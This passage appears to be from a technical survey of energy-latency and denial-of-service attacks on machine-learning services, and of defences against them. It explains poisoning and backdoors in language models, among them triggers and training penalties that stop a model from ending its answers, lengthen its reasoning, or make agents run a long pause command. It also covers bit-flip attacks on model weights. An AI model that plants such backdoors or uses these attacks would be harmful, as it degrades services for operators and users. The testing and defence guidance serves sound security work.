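*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attack can raise the load without adding requests. A small image classifier on a device answers in 1.3 milliseconds when it is confident. Otherwise it sends the image to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The device measures confidence by the gap between its two highest class probabilities. The attacker adds faint noise to images to narrow this gap, so that more of them go to the cloud.

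On 1,000 test images, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to 99.9%. A single noise pattern reused on every image raised it to 79%. An attacker who can choose the images may not need noise. By trying eight ordinary images, they would have about a 99% chance of finding one that the device sends to the cloud. Filters that remove noise can't stop that. All twelve image-processing defences that the researchers tested failed once the attacker took them into account.

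The researchers then simulated the cloud queue with measured service times. The cloud model could handle 36.5 images a second. Of the 50 images users sent each second in total, 23 normally reached the cloud model, but about 36.5 did when half the traffic was hostile. For honest users, the 99th-percentile latency for images sent to the cloud rose from 165 to 1,738 milliseconds.

That tenfold rise depends on the starting load. At 30 images a second, the delay rose only 1.6-fold. The queue held at most 64 images, which limited the delay to about 1.75 seconds (64 × 27.4 milliseconds).

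The same paper proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation. Each user has an allowance of cloud requests that refills at a fixed rate. Logged-in users go first, and the server reserves half the queue for them. An optional cap limits total cloud requests from all users who haven't logged in. When the server rejects an image, the user gets the device's own answer.

Gu and colleagues tested this against an attacker who spread the same cloud load over 250 identities. The latencies are 99th percentiles for admitted requests.

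| Defence | Logged-in users | All honest users | Rejected cloud requests from honest users without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per user | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the total cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Adding the total cap cuts the tail latency from 1.6 seconds to 85 milliseconds but raises rejections from 2.8% to 52.1%. Rejections rise because the attacker sends about 25 images a second and honest users without a login send about 6, while the cap admits only about 15. The server can't distinguish the two groups, so it rejects roughly half of each group's images.

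The researchers estimate that rejections also lower honest users' overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss falls on the 52% who haven't logged in, so their accuracy drops by about 8 points.

A plain total cap without the other measures did almost as well, with a tail latency of 94 milliseconds and 51.9% rejections in a similar test. The other measures became useful when the operator loosened the cap to reject fewer people. With a cap of 32 images a second, they cut the tail latency for logged-in users from 1,623 milliseconds to 76. The full defence therefore suits services where most users log in, but not those that serve mainly anonymous visitors.

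### Finding the most expensive path through several models

Some services pass the output of one model to several others. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attack such pipelines by choosing which branch to overload. In their traffic-monitoring example, a detector sends images of people to a face recogniser and images of cars to a number-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so the attack adds noise that makes the detector report cars that aren't there.

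The headline figures, 2,407 times as much arithmetic and 419 times the latency, come from two different pipelines, both built from models with untrained weights. They show how much a pipeline's structure can multiply the work, but they are little evidence of how trained systems would behave.

A more realistic version used trained models. When every image was hostile, ten images created 9,315 plate-reading jobs instead of 6, and the pipeline's speed fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. Limiting each queue between models to 100 items raised the speed to 0.29–0.40 images a second, but only because the queues dropped about 96% of detections.

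Li and colleagues conclude that a road camera protected this way would miss 96% of passing vehicles. Their test doesn't establish that figure, because most of the dropped detections were false and the researchers didn't count how many were real cars. The concern is still reasonable, since a full queue drops new detections whether or not they are real cars. Limiting the number of plate-reading jobs per image would at least keep one hostile image from taking every place in the queue.

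The tests with mixed traffic are a better guide to a real attack. One hostile image in 100 cut the pipeline's speed from 0.66 to 0.32 images a second, and ten cut it to 0.037. The single hostile image added about 160 seconds to the run, while the ten added about 257 seconds each. A tester should therefore try several shares of hostile traffic instead of extrapolating from one.

A tester should time each branch, because the branch with the most arithmetic may not cause the longest delay. In one version of the traffic pipeline, false cars added more computation than false people, but false people added over three times as much delay.

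### A load test with honest and hostile traffic

The test should run on a separate copy of the service with the same hardware and settings. Every run replays the same recording of ordinary traffic.

| Run | Added to the honest traffic | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The normal delays |
| 2 | Extra ordinary requests | The effect of more traffic |
| 3 | The same number of costly requests, from one account | The effect of extra work per request, compared with run 2 |
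| 4 | The same costly requests, spread over many accounts | Whether limits on each account still hold |

The tester should repeat these runs with extra requests equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the honest traffic, at both an ordinary load and the busiest hour's load. The busiest hour matters because honest users already fill much of the cache then. In Wang and colleagues' tests with realistic traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at such times.

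The log should record the wait for the first token, the time per later token and the number of refusals for honest users, and the free cache, queue length and preemptions for the server. Each run should continue after the hostile requests stop, until delays return to normal, because a backlog can outlast the attack. The honest traffic should include some people with long documents and some without a login, since these users are the most likely to be harmed by a defence. After changing a setting, the tester should repeat both run 1 and run 4, because a defence that slows the service on ordinary days may do more harm than it prevents.

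### Quotas, fair scheduling and isolation

A quota on the number of requests gives little protection, since the most damaging attack on Qwen3-8B took only 73. A quota on cache memory is more direct, and Wang and colleagues expect it to stop a single user from filling the cache. But it can be too strict for honest users. If ten people share a 15,000-token cache equally, each gets 1,500 tokens, which isn't enough for one request of 2,048. The server could let users exceed their quotas when memory is free, but it would then need a way to reclaim that memory.

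A token-based fair scheduler counts the tokens each user has received and next admits a request from the user with the lowest count. If ten users all have requests waiting, an attacker among them gets about a tenth of the tokens. This removes most head-of-line blocking between users, where one user's large request holds up everyone else's. The scheduler doesn't free the memory that running requests already hold, so later tokens may still arrive slowly. Wang and colleagues also warn that strict fairness can starve users who need long contexts.

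Both measures weaken when an attacker opens many accounts. If an attacker has 90 accounts and there are nine honest users, a perfectly fair scheduler would give the attacker about 91% of the tokens. An operator can make this harder by applying limits to each payment method or organisation instead of each account.

Isolation gives a group of customers its own GPUs, so the number of accounts outside the group doesn't affect its service. However, it slows service when there is no attack. If the operator splits the server in the queueing example into two halves, each handles 5 requests a second and receives 3.5, and the mean response time doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 seconds. If all the extra work from the 35% attack falls on one half, that half overloads, while customers on the other half still get responses in 0.67 seconds on average. Reserving places in a shared queue protects customers less.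 In the GateDrain tests, it left logged-in users with a tail latency of 886 milliseconds, because they still had to wait behind requests the server had already admitted.

Wang and colleagues report that vLLM 0.11.2 has neither per-user memory quotas nor fair scheduling by default. The version of SGLang they examined normally prioritises requests that can reuse stored text, switches to arrival order when more than 128 are waiting, and stops admitting requests when the first one doesn't fit. Both programs change often, and a provider may add its own scheduler in front of them, so operators should test the version they run. To check for fair scheduling, the tester queues 100 requests from one account and then one from another. If the single request waits for all 100, the server isn't sharing fairly between users. To check for head-of-line blocking, the tester nearly fills the cache, then sends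 a request too large to fit, followed by a small one that fits. If the small one starts first, the server can skip past a request that doesn't fit.

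## Checking a trained model for built-in slowdowns

A service can be slow because someone has trained a slowdown into the model's weights. Ordinary requests may trigger it. An operator who uses a model or training data from others should test for this before deploying the model.

Some built-in slowdowns affect every input. Others are backdoors, which stay hidden until a request contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker has several ways to add them:

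| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Slowdowns that researchers have studied | What the operator can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The whole training process | Higher energy use on every input | The finished model |
| Federated learning, in which a server combines updates from many participants | Some of the updates | Higher energy use on every input | The combined model, and the updates if the server keeps them |
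| Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples | Some of the examples | Endless answers or longer reasoning after a trigger | The examples and the finished model |
| Downloaded checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights | The weights | All of these | The finished model |

### Sponge poisoning

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, who describe sponge poisoning in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, consider a company that sends its data to an outside firm for training and accepts the model if it is accurate enough. The firm trains the model to produce fewer zeros, so a chip that saves energy by skipping zeros has less to skip. The training minimises

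Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

The first sum covers all training examples and the second covers those the attacker controls. L is the model's error on input x with correct answer y, w stands for the weights, and E estimates how many activations aren't zero. A larger λ makes training favour energy use over accuracy.

Gradient training can't use an exact count of non-zero activations, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an activation leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. The attack uses a smooth substitute:

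E = Σ a² / (a² + σ), summed over all activations a

When σ is 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing, 0.01 adds 0.5, 0.1 adds 0.99 and 1 adds almost exactly 1. Raising an activation from 0.1 to 1 therefore adds only about 0.01 more, so the training makes many neurons slightly active rather than a few neurons very active.

Cinà and colleagues tested two image classifiers on three datasets and applied the altered objective to 5% or 15% of the training updates. Energy use on a simulated chip rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.57, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 points. In the worst case, the clean model used 62.7% of the energy it would need without skipping and the poisoned one used 98.4%, so the attack removed nearly all the savings. The poisoned model was also more accurate than the clean one (79.7% versus 77.1%), so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted it.

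An attacker who controlled 5% of the updates did almost as well as one who controlled 15%. But the main experiments trained a single model in one place, so these results are only indirect evidence about federated learning, where averaging with honest participants' updates could weaken the effect.

To repair a poisoned model, the owner can continue training with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards zeros. This lowered the energy share of the worst-affected model from 98.4% to 55.5%, below that of the clean model. On a road-sign classifier, it lowered the share only from 95.6% to 91.2%, still above the clean model's 70.8%. Cinà and colleagues found that a proper repair takes about as much computation as training a new model, and concluded that discarding the model is more economical. Discarding the model doesn't help a company that outsourced the training because it couldn't afford to do it.

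### Editing a finished model

An attacker can also raise energy use without any training. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) does this by changing a model's biases, the constants that its neurons add to their sums. A higher bias turns some negative sums positive, so the next layer produces fewer zeros. For example, if a neuron's sums follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them are positive. Raising the bias by 1 makes half of them positive.

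The attack runs a few inputs through the model and starts with the biases of the neurons whose sums are most negative. It raises each bias in small steps and undoes a step if energy use falls or the model loses more than a set amount of accuracy, usually five points.

Energy use rose by 1.4% to 13.1% across 15 combinations of model and task. Te Lintelo and colleagues ran sponge poisoning on the same combinations:

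| Models | Increase with SkipSponge | Increase with sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Models that generate or reconstruct images | 4.8–13.1% | 0.1–7.1% |
| Classifiers of handwritten digits | 6.7–11.8% | 6.4–8.9% |
| Classifiers on three harder datasets | 1.4–6.5% | 13.6–38.6% |

SkipSponge needs little data. On one classifier, an attacker who studied the activations on five images could raise energy use by 3.3%, compared with 4.0% for 500 images. The attacker also has to measure accuracy after each step, which may take more images.

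Te Lintelo and colleagues call SkipSponge stealthy because it changes the activations much less than sponge poisoning does. A careful accuracy test could still catch it. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99% to 94%, or about six times as many errors. When they limited the accuracy loss on a ResNet-18 classifier to one percentage point, the same as for sponge poisoning, SkipSponge raised energy use by 2.1%, compared with 22.6% for sponge poisoning.

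They also tried to remove both attacks. These are the remaining energy increases for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 22.6% |
| Random noise on the convolutional weights | 2.9% | 22.5% |
| Negative noise on the biases | 0.8% | 22.6% |
| An upper limit on the biases | −0.1% | 22.7% |
| Setting positive biases to zero, then retraining briefly | 0.8% | 22.7% |

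Defences aimed at the biases work here because SkipSponge changes only the biases, while sponge poisoning changes weights throughout the model. These defences worked less well on other models. On a model that reconstructs digits, the increase fell only from 13.1% to between 10.2% and 12.8%. On an image generator, setting biases to zero removed most of the increase but visibly damaged the pictures.

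*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) reports that pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, significantly reduced the energy use and delay that sponge poisoning added. Pruning can also make a clean model use less energy and respond faster, so an operator who tries it should compare the result with a clean model pruned the same way.

All the energy figures for SkipSponge and for Cinà and colleagues' attack come from simulation. Te Lintelo and colleagues note that the zero-skipping chips cited in this research exist only as designs tested in simulators. They also cite Paul and Kourtellis, who tested sponge poisoning on mobile phones and found that running time rose by 13% on average and that the batteries of low-end phones drained 15% faster. The effect on real devices may therefore be modest.

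### Training a language model not to stop

Poisoning can do far more damage to a language model, because its answers have no natural maximum length. The model learns when to stop from training examples that finish with the end token. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) changed a few of these examples.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples through OpenAI's public service for less than a dollar. Nine examples were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request for repetition with a response as long as the model's output limit. Afterwards, GPT-4o's answers to 100 similar requests averaged the full 16,384-token limit, compared with 489 tokens after fine-tuning on clean data. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed about the same length.

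The one bad example made up a tenth of the training data here, so a single bad example among thousands might not have the same effect. The format of the bad example also mattered. When it was a long article, the model averaged only 1,433 tokens, even on the request it had trained on.

An attacker who publishes a model can alter the training process as well as the data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned open models on data in which 1% of the examples contained a short trigger phrase. The table gives the average number of tokens in answers to questions containing the trigger, with each answer limited to 16,384 tokens.

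| Change to the examples with the trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | 135 | 153 | 125 |
| End token removed | 135 | 152 | 2,843 |
| End token removed, answer replaced with a short repetitive one | 4,485 | 8,349 | 9,636 |
| End token removed, training penalty on the end token | 16,384 | 15,566 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, these models' answers averaged between 112 and 164 tokens. The penalty in the last row adds

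λ × (1/K) Σ log P_i(end), summed over the K positions in the answer

to the usual training error. Like Engorgio's search for prompts, this pushes down P_i(end), the end token's probability, at every position.

Using more poisoned examples can make the attack easier to notice. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty still produced answers of 16,384 tokens with only 0.1% of the examples poisoned. At 10%, it also lengthened answers to prompts without the trigger to 392 tokens, which a simple comparison would reveal.

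Gao and colleagues measured these models right after the poisoned fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive later safety training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o for safety before it was fine-tuned on the poisoned example, which shows only that earlier safety training didn't prevent the attack.

Poisoned agents can waste time without generating many tokens. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples for agents that operate a computer, the trigger made the agents run a command that pauses for about 28 hours. The attack worked in 90% of tests on the smaller of two models and 100% on the larger. Counting output tokens would miss this delay, so an acceptance test for an agent must also record how long each task takes.

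### Backdoors that lengthen reasoning

A backdoor can also lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its answer. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose how much reasoning to add. The attacker publishes a poisoned model, waits for someone to build a service on it, and then sends the service requests that contain a trigger word. In the training examples, the reasoning includes one more redundant check for each repetition of the word, so the model learns to reason longer when the word appears more often.

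On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 254 tokens with no trigger word, 704 with one and 859 with two. Across five models and three datasets, poisoned models given two trigger words used 2.9 to 5.8 times as many tokens as clean models given the same input.

The absolute increase is small, as six hundred extra tokens would cost $0.03 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The baseline is also unusually low for a reasoning model, because Yi and colleagues had fine-tuned both the clean and the poisoned models on short reasoning, mostly under 500 tokens. This may explain why some of the added reasoning was evidently useful, raising the poisoned model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45% without the trigger to 64% with two trigger words.

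In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect, with reasoning on MATH-500 growing more than 17-fold. They poisoned 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than Gao and colleagues needed. The trigger is an unusually worded instruction to check the reasoning, which looks like something a user might write. To create each poisoned example, they had a language model write a long, fluent passage that fits the subject but adds no real steps, and placed it before the correct reasoning.

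Because this method selects one best passage, the same long text should appear in many poisoned examples, and a defender should be able to find it by searching for duplicates. An attacker could avoid this by using many different passages.

### An acceptance test for a new checkpoint

The tester first compares the new model with a trusted version. For an update, this can be the version already in service. For a fine-tuned model, a better comparison is the same base model, fine-tuned in the same way on data the operator has checked. Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings on the same hardware, and the tester records output tokens, reasoning tokens, time, energy and the share of answers that reach the output limit.

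The prompts should cover several kinds of task, because a backdoor can affect ordinary answers on some tasks but not others. Without the trigger, one of Yi and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 269 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 262 for the clean version. On a set of general reasoning questions, the poisoned model averaged 87 tokens and the clean one 50. Longer answers don't prove tampering, since a better model may explain more, but the supplier should be able to account for them.

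If the model will run on a chip that skips zeros, the tester should also count non-zero activations in each layer. The count is exact for a given input, so it can reveal a 1% or 2% increase that would be hard to see on a power meter. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations in every layer of one classifier by 10% to 50%, while SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and sometimes added only a few percentage points.

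A fixed energy threshold is a poor substitute for comparison with a trusted version of the model. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, clean classifiers used 63% to 77% of the energy they would need without skipping, and poisoned ones used 81% to 98%. But the clean ResNet-18 that Shumailov and colleagues tested on natural photographs used 87%, so an 80% threshold would have rejected it.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model should also inspect the examples. The tester can count answers that lack an end token. This count should come after the training software has prepared the data, because software that shortens long examples can accidentally cut off the ending. The tester should also look for extremely long or repetitive answers and for long passages that appear in several examples. Finding no missing endings doesn't prove that a supplier's model is clean. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the examples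 kept their end tokens, but the training penalty alone produced answers of about 14,800 tokens.

To find possible triggers, the tester can check whether examples that share a phrase have unusually long answers or missing endings. If 1% of 10,000 examples are poisoned, 100 of them share the trigger, and the pattern should stand out. At 0.1%, only ten do, and it is harder to rule out chance.

Last, the tester probes the finished model by adding suspicious phrases from the data to ordinary questions, once and then several times in a row, and by making plain requests to repeat something or count. The plain requests would have exposed the poisoned GPT-4o. With access to the weights, the tester can also search for inputs that suppress the end token, as the Engorgio attack does. Such inputs also work on clean models, so the result matters only if it is much easier to keep the new model generating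 than the trusted one.

### Rare triggers and checksums

A model can pass all these checks and still contain a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears once in 100,000 ordinary requests, a test with 10,000 of them misses it about 90% of the time. A trigger that honest users never type won't appear in any sample of their requests.

Guessing triggers doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers, and a million tests would cover 0.04% of them. The tester can't limit the search to natural phrases either, because Gao and colleagues found that a meaningless string worked about as well as a natural one.

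Testing a model on ordinary requests can still bound the damage that honest users are likely to cause. Suppose a phrase appears in one request in a thousand (p = 0.001) and makes the answer 123 times as long (A = 123), which is the increase in Gao and colleagues' strongest result on Llama-2-7B. The bill for output then grows by about 12%, according to the formula 1 + p(A − 1). But an attacker who knows the trigger can send it as often as the service allows, so the operator needs an output limit even if the model passes the test.

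Operators sometimes rely on a checksum, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. If the code for a downloaded model matches the one the publisher lists, the file is almost certainly the one that was published. This check would detect edits to the biases in a copy on another website, but not a slowdown the publisher trained into the model, because the backdoor was already in the file when the publisher calculated the code.

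A checksum is more useful after the acceptance test. The operator can record the checksum of the file that passed and compare it each time a server loads the model. A match confirms that the test results apply to the loaded file. This check doesn't detect changes to the weights once they are in the server's memory.

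## Protecting model weights from bit flips

A server copies a model's weights from a file into memory and may use that copy for weeks. If a bit changes in memory, the file and its checksum stay correct, but the server computes every later answer with the altered weights. An attacker can cause such changes through Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows.

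People who use an altered copy of the model send ordinary questions, so filters that examine prompts, documents or accounts can't detect the attack. The effect lasts until someone restores clean weights, and restarting the model may not be enough. Operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, to make reloading faster. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip bits in this cached copy. The server then loads the altered weights from the cache the next time it loads the model, even though the file on disk is still correct. A checksum detects this only if the software calculates it from the same bytes that it loads.

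The damage is limited because other replicas (copies of the model on other servers) keep their clean weights. If one of ten replicas gives answers eight times as long, the bill for output grows by about 70%. The growth may be smaller if the service sends new requests to the least busy replica, because the altered one will usually be busy. The output limit also still applies, because the serving software enforces it.

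### How BitHydra chooses its bits

BitHydra, which Yan and colleagues first described in 2025 and revised in February 2026, makes a model less likely to produce the end token. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h. It also stores a row of output weights, w, for every token in its dictionary. The logit of token t is

logit(t) = w_t · h

BitHydra changes only the end token's row. It searches for the bit flips that minimise Σ P_i(end), the sum of the end token's probabilities over all output positions. Engorgio's search for prompts includes the same sum.

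Restricting the changes to one row keeps the text fluent. The relative odds of two other tokens, a and b, are

P(a) / P(b) = e^logit(a) / e^logit(b)

and neither logit depends on the end token's row. If the end token's probability falls from p to p′, the probability of every other token is multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). If p falls from 50% to almost zero, for example, all the others double, and a word that was three times as likely as another still is.

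Therefore, if the server always picks the most likely token, the altered model writes the same answer as the clean model up to the point where the clean model stops. The proof establishes little about the text after that point, because the altered model then has to continue an answer that is already complete.

The tested models store each weight in eight bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by one step, and flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps. A row of 4,096 weights has 32,768 bits, which gives about 50 million billion ways to choose four of them. BitHydra therefore starts with an easier problem, in which each bit can take any value between 0 and 1. It follows the gradient and uses penalties to pull the values back towards 0 or 1 and to discourage large numbers of changes. It then ranks the real bits by how far their values moved and how much each bit matters, tests the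 top few on the model, and keeps the flip that produces the longest answers. It repeats this process for each further flip.

BitHydra's convergence proof covers an easier problem than finding the best bits to flip, so it doesn't show that the attack finds them. A simpler method that picked weights by gradient alone needed 3 to 26 flips for similar results, so a defender shouldn't count on the search being difficult.

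### What one to four flips did

Yan and colleagues tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters on 100 prompts each, with an output limit of 2,048 tokens. After one to four flips, between 90% and 100% of the answers reached the limit on every model. Six of the ten show the range:

| Model | Flips | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Answers at the limit | Amplification factor |
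|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 1,117 | 2,048 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 2 | 385 | 2,011 | 98% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% | 5.3 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model has the smallest factor because its ordinary answers were already long.

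On Llama-2-7B, Samantha and Vicuna, BitHydra drove 98%, 93% and 90% of answers to the length limit, compared with 89%, 48% and 10% for Engorgio's prompts. Crafted prompts may still be at least as serious a threat to a public service, because anyone can send one and few people can alter the server's memory. Yan and colleagues also adapted an earlier attack that flips bits anywhere in the model. It reached 85% on Samantha, but Vicuna's answers shrank to an average of three tokens, so flips outside the end token's row can easily break a model.

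A higher temperature weakens the attack somewhat. At 1.0, the share of Llama-3's answers that reached the limit fell from 100% to 71%.

Yan and colleagues tried two defences on three models. They first fine-tuned the model to change which bits were critical, but 81% to 94% of answers still reached the length limit. They then clipped each layer's weights to their original range, and 79% to 100% still reached it. Clipping probably does so little because an altered 8-bit weight rarely leaves that range. They did not test any defence that checks whether the weights have changed.

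### Whether the answers stay useful

Yan and colleagues aimed to lengthen answers "without compromising task accuracy", but they measured grammar and readability instead of accuracy. Grammar errors stayed at or below two per hundred words. On a standard readability scale, Llama-3's score fell from 50.6 to 41.6 and Qwen1.5-1.8B's fell by about one point. A fluent answer can score well on both measures even if it has nothing to do with the question.

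In examples of the attack's output, Llama-3 correctly names the capital of France, then repeats praise of Paris until it reaches the output limit. Samantha explains linear regression, then repeats good wishes to the reader. Vicuna lists countries and starts repeating them, while Qwen1.5 generates new questions and answers them.

A person could read the answer in the first few lines and ignore the rest, but would probably notice the problem and complain. Software that reads the answer may fail, since a program that expects a single label gets a long text, and an agent might act on an instruction the model invented. Yan and colleagues also report that some long outputs revealed hidden system prompts. The example they print is weak evidence of a leak, because it contains stock phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant", which the model could have learned in training.

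### The Groundhog attack on expert routing

The Groundhog attack (August 2026) applies to mixture-of-experts models. Lin and colleagues noticed that some experts are much more active when an answer is about to end. For expert i in layer l, they define an activation shift:

τ(l, i) = (share of end-token positions where the expert is active) − (share of other positions where it is active)

An expert that the router selects at 90% of end-token positions and 10% of other positions has a shift of 0.8. For experts that process every token, Lin and colleagues instead compare how heavily the layer weights their output. The attack then changes the router's weights so that the router stops selecting the experts with the largest shifts, which takes three bit flips per expert.

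They selected the experts in two ways, taking either two to six from the single layer that affects answer length most or 16 to 40 from the whole model. They tested both methods on Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The four tasks were sorting news articles by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, summarising conversations and answering questions about a passage.

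Before flipping any bits, Lin and colleagues switched the experts off by hand, setting their scores so low that the router could never choose them. They treat these results as upper bounds on what bit flips can do. The medians below cover the 16 combinations of model and task.

| Experts chosen from | Median increase, switched off by hand | Median increase, bit flips | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
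| One layer | About 2,000% | 78% | 6 to 18 |
| The whole model | 512% | 512% | 48 to 120 |

The paper's headline figure comes from the manual tests on one layer, where switching off an average of fewer than four experts produced an average increase of 5,912%. Two of the 16 results account for about 70% of that figure, and both are for sorting news, where a normal answer can be a few tokens long. With actual bit flips in one layer, the typical answer was less than twice as long as normal.

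The manual results aren't strict upper bounds either. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, manually switching off experts in one layer lengthened the answers about positive and negative texts by 5,820%, while bit flips lengthened them by 87,300%. (The paper's introduction gives the largest increase as 87 times, about a tenth of this figure.) But the bit flips also reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to 2%.

The results for Mixtral better support the claim that answers stay useful. With flips across the whole model, its answers about news articles grew 2,510% longer, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. On the passage questions, quality barely changed, but answers grew only 48% longer.

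The tests on agents and reasoning used manual switching only. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, normally made about four plans per task. With experts switched off across the whole model, it made nine and ran to its limit of 25 steps on all ten tasks. The total length of its plans grew by 576% on average, though some became strings of numbers. Switching off the experts tied to the end of the reasoning phase lengthened Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning by 204% to 271%.

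BitHydra and Groundhog both tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite. BitHydra needed two bit flips to drive 98% of the model's answers to the length limit, while Groundhog used 18 or 120. The tests used different prompts and length limits, but they suggest that an operator who protects only the routers would leave the easier target, the weights BitHydra flips, unprotected.

### Bit flips in an object detector

Earlier, *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (Sistla, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used bit flips to slow an object detector. A detector normally gives background regions a low score, so the filter that removes duplicates receives few boxes from them. The attack searched for weights where bit flips would raise those scores. With 31 flips, it increased latency by a factor of 20.4, to 71.6 milliseconds, and sent up to 38,000 boxes to the filter.

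With 38,000 boxes, the filter may have to compare about 722 million pairs. Capping the number of boxes that enter the filter limits that work, whether the false boxes come from altered images or altered weights. Sistla and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, has some of the validation data and gets the victim to run a malicious program.

### Testing the assumptions behind these attacks

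BitHydra and Groundhog both assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, runs code on the same physical server and can flip exactly the right bits.

The first assumption is reasonable for open models, because anyone can download them. Private fine-tuning may not help much, since most answers still reached the limit after Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their models. An attacker would have to steal a closed model's weights first, and the theft would probably worry the provider more than longer answers would.

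The second assumption can hold if a provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU, or if it passes the weights through the main memory of a server that also runs other customers' programs.

The third assumption, that an attacker can change particular bits on a working server, is the least certain because neither paper demonstrates it. Lin and colleagues state that they did not physically flip bits on a live system. Yan and colleagues describe no physical memory faults in their experiments, and their method tests each candidate bit flip by applying it to the model. Both papers therefore show only what happens once the bits have changed.

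An attacker can't flip any bit they like, because only some memory cells flip. They have to get the target weight placed in memory so that the right bit falls on one of those cells. Each extra flip makes this harder, so the 48 to 120 flips that Groundhog needs for its whole-model version look much less practical than BitHydra's single flip in Llama-3.

### Rowhammer on GPUs since 2025

Researchers have known for over a decade that Rowhammer works on ordinary server memory, but the first results on separate graphics cards came in 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, reports eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers tested four memory banks for 30 hours each. They found no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM2e memory, or on an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

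Three more attacks followed in April 2026. They corrupt page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use. An attacker who controls those records can read and write other programs' memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, while cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 resisted.

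GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the whole computer if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a report that it is off by default in BIOS settings. A third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack* (2026), its developers also used it to make a model less accurate.

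An attacker who gains control of the page tables can write a new value to a weight directly, so the weight doesn't have to be stored in a weak memory cell. This weakens the objection that an attacker can't flip exactly the right bits. The same attacker could also steal data or take over the server, which might harm the operator more than longer answers would.

The most recent work is Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they found these rates of flips:

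| Card, all with GDDR6 | Flips per gigabyte | Roughly one flip in |
|---|---|---|
| A6000, in GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | 540 million bits |
| A6000, in GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | 75,000 bits |
| A5000, in GPUThor (2026) | 377,552 | 23,000 bits |

The bit-flip rate on the same type of card rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year because the attack improved. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer versions of GDDR6. This is good news for many providers, since large models often run on cards with HBM, but it doesn't prove that HBM is safe from a better attack. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that examined this kind of disturbance in HBM2 chips.

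The type of GPU memory also doesn't protect the copy of the weights cached in the server's main memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues cite attacks on ordinary memory that caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, and others that worked on memory with error correction.

### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can detect errors. On the workstation cards in the GPUThor tests, one extra byte appears to protect each block of 16 bytes. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three or more flips can cause a faulty correction that leaves the block with a wrong value and gives no warning.

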